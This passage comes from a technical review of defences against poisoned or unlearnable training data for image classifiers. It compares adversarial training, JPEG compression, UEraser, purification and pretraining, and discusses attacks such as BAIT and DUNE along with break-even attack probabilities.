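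The loss of accuracy may also fall unevenly across classes. Tao and colleagues list this among the limitations of their defence and suggest that training methods designed for fairness could reduce it. An average loss of 9.4 points over ten classes could mean 4 points in nine of them and 58 in the tenth. This complicates the check for attacks on a single class, because unusually low accuracy in one class may come from the defence instead of an attack. Comparing the class's accuracy on trusted images under both kinds of training should help to identify the cause, since an attack would ruin accuracy under standard training, while a side effect of the defence would appear only under adversarial training.

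### The break-even probability

Whether the cost is worth paying depends on how likely an attack is. Let c be the clean accuracy that adversarial training loses when there is no attack, and s the accuracy it saves when there is one. If the probability of an attack is p, the defence raises expected accuracy when ps is greater than (1 − p)c. The two are equal at

$$p^*=\frac{c}{c+s}$$

The P1 attack perturbs each training picture towards a wrong class. In the 2021 results, adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean data from 94.62% to 85.18%, a loss c of 9.44 points. Under P1, it raises accuracy from 15.70% to 84.18%, a gain s of 68.48 points. Standard and adversarial training therefore have equal expected accuracy when the chance of attack, p*, is 9.44/77.92, or about 12%. At a 10% chance of attack, expected accuracy is 86.7% with standard training and 85.1% with adversarial training. At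 20%, the figures are 78.8% and 85.0%.

The table gives the break-even probability for all six attacks, calculated from the accuracies that Tao and colleagues report.

| Attack | PGD adversarial training | FAT |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 attack | 12.3% | 9.3% |
| P1 (wrong class) | 12.1% | 9.3% |
| P2 (true class) | 27.1% | 20.6% |
| P3 (wrong class, class-wide) | 10.9% | 8.7% |
| P4 (true class, class-wide) | 11.9% | 9.2% |
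| P5 (random, class-wide) | 11.3% | 8.5% |

P2 stands out because it harms standard training less, so the defence has less lost accuracy to recover. For the other five attacks, p* depends mostly on c. Once an attack has reduced accuracy to near chance, making it stronger hardly changes p*, whereas reducing c lowers p* almost in proportion.

One way to reduce the defence's loss of clean accuracy is to use a smaller budget. In the 2026 experiments by Zhu and colleagues, a budget of 4/255 lowers clean accuracy by 4.68 points. Against the attack by Fowl and colleagues, the smaller budget lowers the break-even probability from 11.6% to 5.7%. Against stable error-minimising noise (SEM), however, it raises that probability from 11.6% to 23.8%, because it leaves most of the damage in place.

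Harder datasets raise the threshold. On CIFAR-100, Zhu and colleagues got 76.65% accuracy with standard training on clean data and under 4% on data perturbed by Fowl and colleagues' method. In their 2022 experiments, Tao and colleagues got 56.15% with adversarial training on clean data and 52.14% on data with a similar perturbation. Together, these figures give a break-even probability of about 30%, though this is only a rough estimate because the two papers trained their networks differently.

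Sometimes there is no break-even point, because adversarial training gives lower accuracy than standard training whether or not the data is poisoned. This is true of ENTF, which hardly affects standard training, and can be true of random class-wide noise. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested this noise (P5) on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, ResNet-18 reached 55.28% accuracy with standard training and 44.05% with adversarial training.

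The calculation makes several assumptions:

- Every point of accuracy is worth the same. If a model with 15% accuracy would ruin a product, the defender should give more weight to the points saved under attack. Counting them three times over lowers the threshold for P1 from 12% to 4%.
- The attacker perturbs the whole dataset. If half of it is clean, standard training usually loses less to the attack than adversarial training would cost.
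- The attack stays within the defence budget.
- The probability of an attack does not depend on the defence. An attacker who learns that a company always uses standard training has more reason to try.
- The defender has to commit to one method without seeing how well it worked.

The last assumption matters most, and a defender can often avoid it. With a thousand trusted test images, the defender can train a standard network and switch to adversarial training only if that network fails. At a 12% chance of attack, this takes about as much computing as two standard runs on average, compared with eight for adversarial training from the start. The defender also gets the better of the two methods' accuracies in each case, 94.62% with no attack and 84.18% under P1. The break-even probability is therefore useful mainly to defenders who have no trusted test images or can't train twice.

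### Cheaper defences without a guarantee

Adversarial training has alternatives besides standard training. Zhu and colleagues tested several other defences on clean CIFAR-10 data and on eight attacked versions of it. The table gives ResNet-18's percentage accuracy on clean test images for these defences, and for adversarial training against the same eight attacks.

| Defence | Clean training data | Lowest under attack | Highest under attack |
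|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 94.45 | 9.95 | 24.17 |
| Mixup | 95.83 | 10.78 | 27.22 |
| UEraser | 93.28 | 67.14 | 93.39 |
| JPEG compression | 82.71 | 80.84 | 83.10 |
| Orthogonal projection | 88.82 | 19.29 | 86.96 |
| AVA | 89.15 | 85.13 | 88.72 |
| D-VAE | 93.29 | 84.86 | 91.49 |
| LE | 92.32 | 84.30 | 90.93 |
| Adversarial training, 8/255 | 85.10 | 70.56 | 85.99 |

AVA, D-VAE and LE use a generative model to clean the images before training. Each beat adversarial training on clean data and under all eight attacks. On these figures, adversarial training is a poor choice for a defender who can run one of them. Its main advantages are that it needs no other model and that the bound covers attacks nobody has invented yet, as long as they stay within the budget.

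#### Compression and greyscale

Liu, Zhao and Larson proposed image shortcut squeezing in 2023. It compresses each training image as a JPEG or converts it to greyscale, then trains the model in the standard way. JPEG compression discards fine detail, where most small perturbations are. The method needs only one extra pass over the data.

The loss in accuracy from compression depends on the quality setting, where a lower number means stronger compression. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, clean accuracy was 78.52% at quality 6 and 88.17% at quality 30. At quality 30, accuracy under seven attacks ranged from 81.50% to 88.41%. This setting gave higher accuracy than adversarial training at 8/255, both on clean data and under five of the seven attacks.

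Greyscale is less reliable. Wang, Zhang and colleagues got 89.09% accuracy with it on error-minimising noise, so greyscale alone can't reduce accuracy much. But they got only 20.99% on the attack by Fowl and colleagues, and 9.66% on the SEP attack. Greyscale removes differences between the colour channels, so a pattern that changes all three channels together remains.

#### Strong augmentation

Ordinary augmentation gives almost no protection. Mixup (which blends pairs of images), Cutout (which removes patches) and CutMix (which swaps patches) each left accuracy below 28% under all eight attacks.

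UEraser, which trains on the most damaging of several altered copies of each image, loses only about one point on clean data. Under most attacks it is also well ahead of adversarial training in accuracy. It does worse on robust error-minimising noise (REM) and SEM, where it reached about 70% and adversarial training reached 86%. If a defender must choose between these two methods and REM is the only possible attack, adversarial training is 8.18 points less accurate than UEraser on clean data and 16.36 points more accurate under attack. The probability of attack would therefore have to exceed a third for adversarial training to be the better choice. This threshold is much higher than the 12% for P1 because the alternative here is UEraser, which is better than standard training.

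UEraser's results are not very consistent, though. On autoregressive noise it reached 93.32% in tests by Zhu and colleagues but only 45.83% in tests by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, whose three runs also varied widely on some datasets. Short training may partly explain this. Dang and colleagues say UEraser needs 200 epochs where standard training needs 30, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained for 80.

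Dang and colleagues tried to replace UEraser's random choice of alterations with a learned one. They trained a network on the perturbed data until it relied on the shortcut, then used gradients to search up to 18 image operations for combinations that raised the network's loss. On error-minimising noise, the learned combinations gave 80.0% accuracy, compared with 77.29% for random combinations of the same operations. On two attacks not used in the search, the random combinations did better.

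#### Purification

Purification with a diffusion model typically adds noise to an image and has the model remove it, in the hope that the attacker's pattern disappears too. According to *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026), generative purification restores images well but relies on auxiliary data and elaborate architectures, which limits its use on large datasets. If a purifier was trained on clean CIFAR-10 images, its results on CIFAR-10 are weak evidence of how well it would work for a defender who has no clean images.

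Denoising with a diffusion model also works best on faint noise. ECLIPSE, another diffusion method, reached at least 82% accuracy on ten of the twelve earlier attacks that Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested, but only 61.47% when the attacker changed a single pixel and 34.18% on CUDA, which blurs each class differently. Training a diffusion model to remove noise does not necessarily teach it to undo a blur.

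#### Added clean data

Adding a few thousand clean, labelled images does not reduce accuracy when there is no attack, and in tests by Fowl and colleagues it did slightly better than adversarial training when there was one. If the attack still does harm after clean images are added, as the Bayes-error attack does, the defender can discard the perturbed images and train only on the clean ones.

#### Pretrained models

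Instead of training image classifiers from scratch, many people now fine-tune a network pretrained on a large dataset. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Priors Backfire*, found that this alone can protect against delusive attacks. They fine-tuned all the weights of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| CIFAR-10 training data | From scratch | Pretrained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | – | 84.10 |
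| Error-minimising noise | 16.42 | 61.82 |
| Transferable noise (TUE) | 10.67 | 82.72 |
| Robust error-minimising noise (REM) | 15.18 | 74.46 |
| Linearly separable noise (LSP) | 13.54 | 54.20 |
| Game-theoretic noise (GUE) | 13.25 | 23.17 |
| BAIT | 10.18 | 14.40 |

A pretrained network already has features for ears and wheels, so it can use those to fit the labels and rely less on the shortcut. When Li and colleagues replaced the pretrained layers one by one with untrained ones, accuracy on perturbed data steadily fell. The protection also depends on how well the earlier training suits the new task. A network learns little about digits from ImageNet, and on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, the same network reached 90.96% accuracy with clean data but only 37.55% with error-minimising noise.

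The clean result of 84.10% is about ten points lower than other papers report for this network trained from scratch. Differences in training may explain part of the gap, but pretraining may also have lowered accuracy.

### Which defences newer attacks have beaten

BAIT, the last row of the table, is Li and colleagues' attack on pretrained models. The attacker trains a pretrained network on the perturbed images with their true labels, then adjusts the noise so that the network classifies a cat picture carrying the "dog" pattern as a dog. Repeating these two steps produces patterns strong enough to override what the network learned in pretraining. Adding JPEG compression to pretraining left accuracy below 28% at quality 20 and above. At quality 10, accuracy rose to 68.08%, but such strong compression lowers clean accuracy to 73.95%. BAIT's perturbations stay within 8/255, so Theorem 1 applies,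 and adversarial training would be a natural defence to try.

DUNE, an attack by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, combines ℓ∞ noise with a colour shift for each class and defeats a wider range of defences. The table compares it with the twelve earlier attacks in the same tests of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. COIN is a defence designed for blurring attacks such as CUDA.

| Defence | Twelve earlier attacks | DUNE |
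|---|---|---|
| None | 9.42 to 31.41 | 13.26 |
| Greyscale | 9.66 to 89.52 | 10.18 |
| Orthogonal projection | 12.58 to 89.73 | 12.81 |
| COIN | 18.82 to 81.56 | 19.21 |
| UEraser | 22.79 to 90.23 | 19.55 |
| Adversarial training | 32.43 to 84.72 | 24.96 |
| JPEG compression | 43.31 to 81.58 | 28.88 |
| ECLIPSE | 34.18 to 87.22 | 57.49 |

The colour shift defeats adversarial training. With only the noise, which stays within 8/255, adversarial training reached between 77.50% and 78.91% accuracy. With only the shift, it reached between 28.96% and 42.47%. The defence budget in these tests may also have been too small, because accuracy on SEM was 32.43%, close to what Zhu and colleagues got at 4/255 and far below the 85.99% they got at 8/255.

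A defender who thinks of a fixed colour shift can easily undo it. Adding a constant to every red value in a picture raises the average red value by the same amount, so subtracting each channel's average removes the shift, except where values were clipped at the limits of the range. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues normalised each channel this way before JPEG compression, accuracy on DUNE rose from 28.88% to 67.97%.

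The same step could make Theorem 1 apply to DUNE again. After the subtraction, only the ℓ∞ noise minus its average remains. This perturbation is at most 16/255 and probably close to 8/255, since noise of mixed signs averages to nearly zero. A defender could therefore train adversarially on normalised images and normalise test images before classifying them, though this combination still needs testing.

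The defences rank differently on the 100-class ImageNet subset. UEraser was the most consistent there, with accuracy between 49.22% and 53.40% under all five attacks tested, including DUNE. Adversarial training ranged from 15.00% to 44.05%.

As Zhang and colleagues point out in their survey, whoever perturbs a dataset cannot improve the perturbation after release. A defender with a dataset perturbed in 2023 can therefore try every defence published since, but needs clean images to see which one has worked.

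### Conditions that favour each choice

Standard training is the best choice when thousands of unrelated people supplied the data. It is also the right starting point when the defender has enough trusted images to notice a failure.

If the standard network fails and the defender has trusted images to compare results on, the easiest remedies should come first. Normalising the channels and compressing the images take minutes of work, and starting from a pretrained network takes little more if a suitable one exists. UEraser is worth the longer training when clean accuracy matters a great deal. Purification suits a defender who has a generative model from a trustworthy source and suspects faint noise rather than blurring. If the defender has several thousand clean labelled images, adding them to the training set may be enough.

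Adversarial training makes most sense when one party has handled the whole dataset, the defender has no clean images to test on, and the chance of an attack is above roughly 10%, or 30% for a harder dataset. The attack must also be one that a small ball can cover. The case is stronger if the attacker is likely to know about the other defences and design around them, or if the finished model will face test-time attacks, since the defender would then have to accept most of the loss in clean accuracy anyway.
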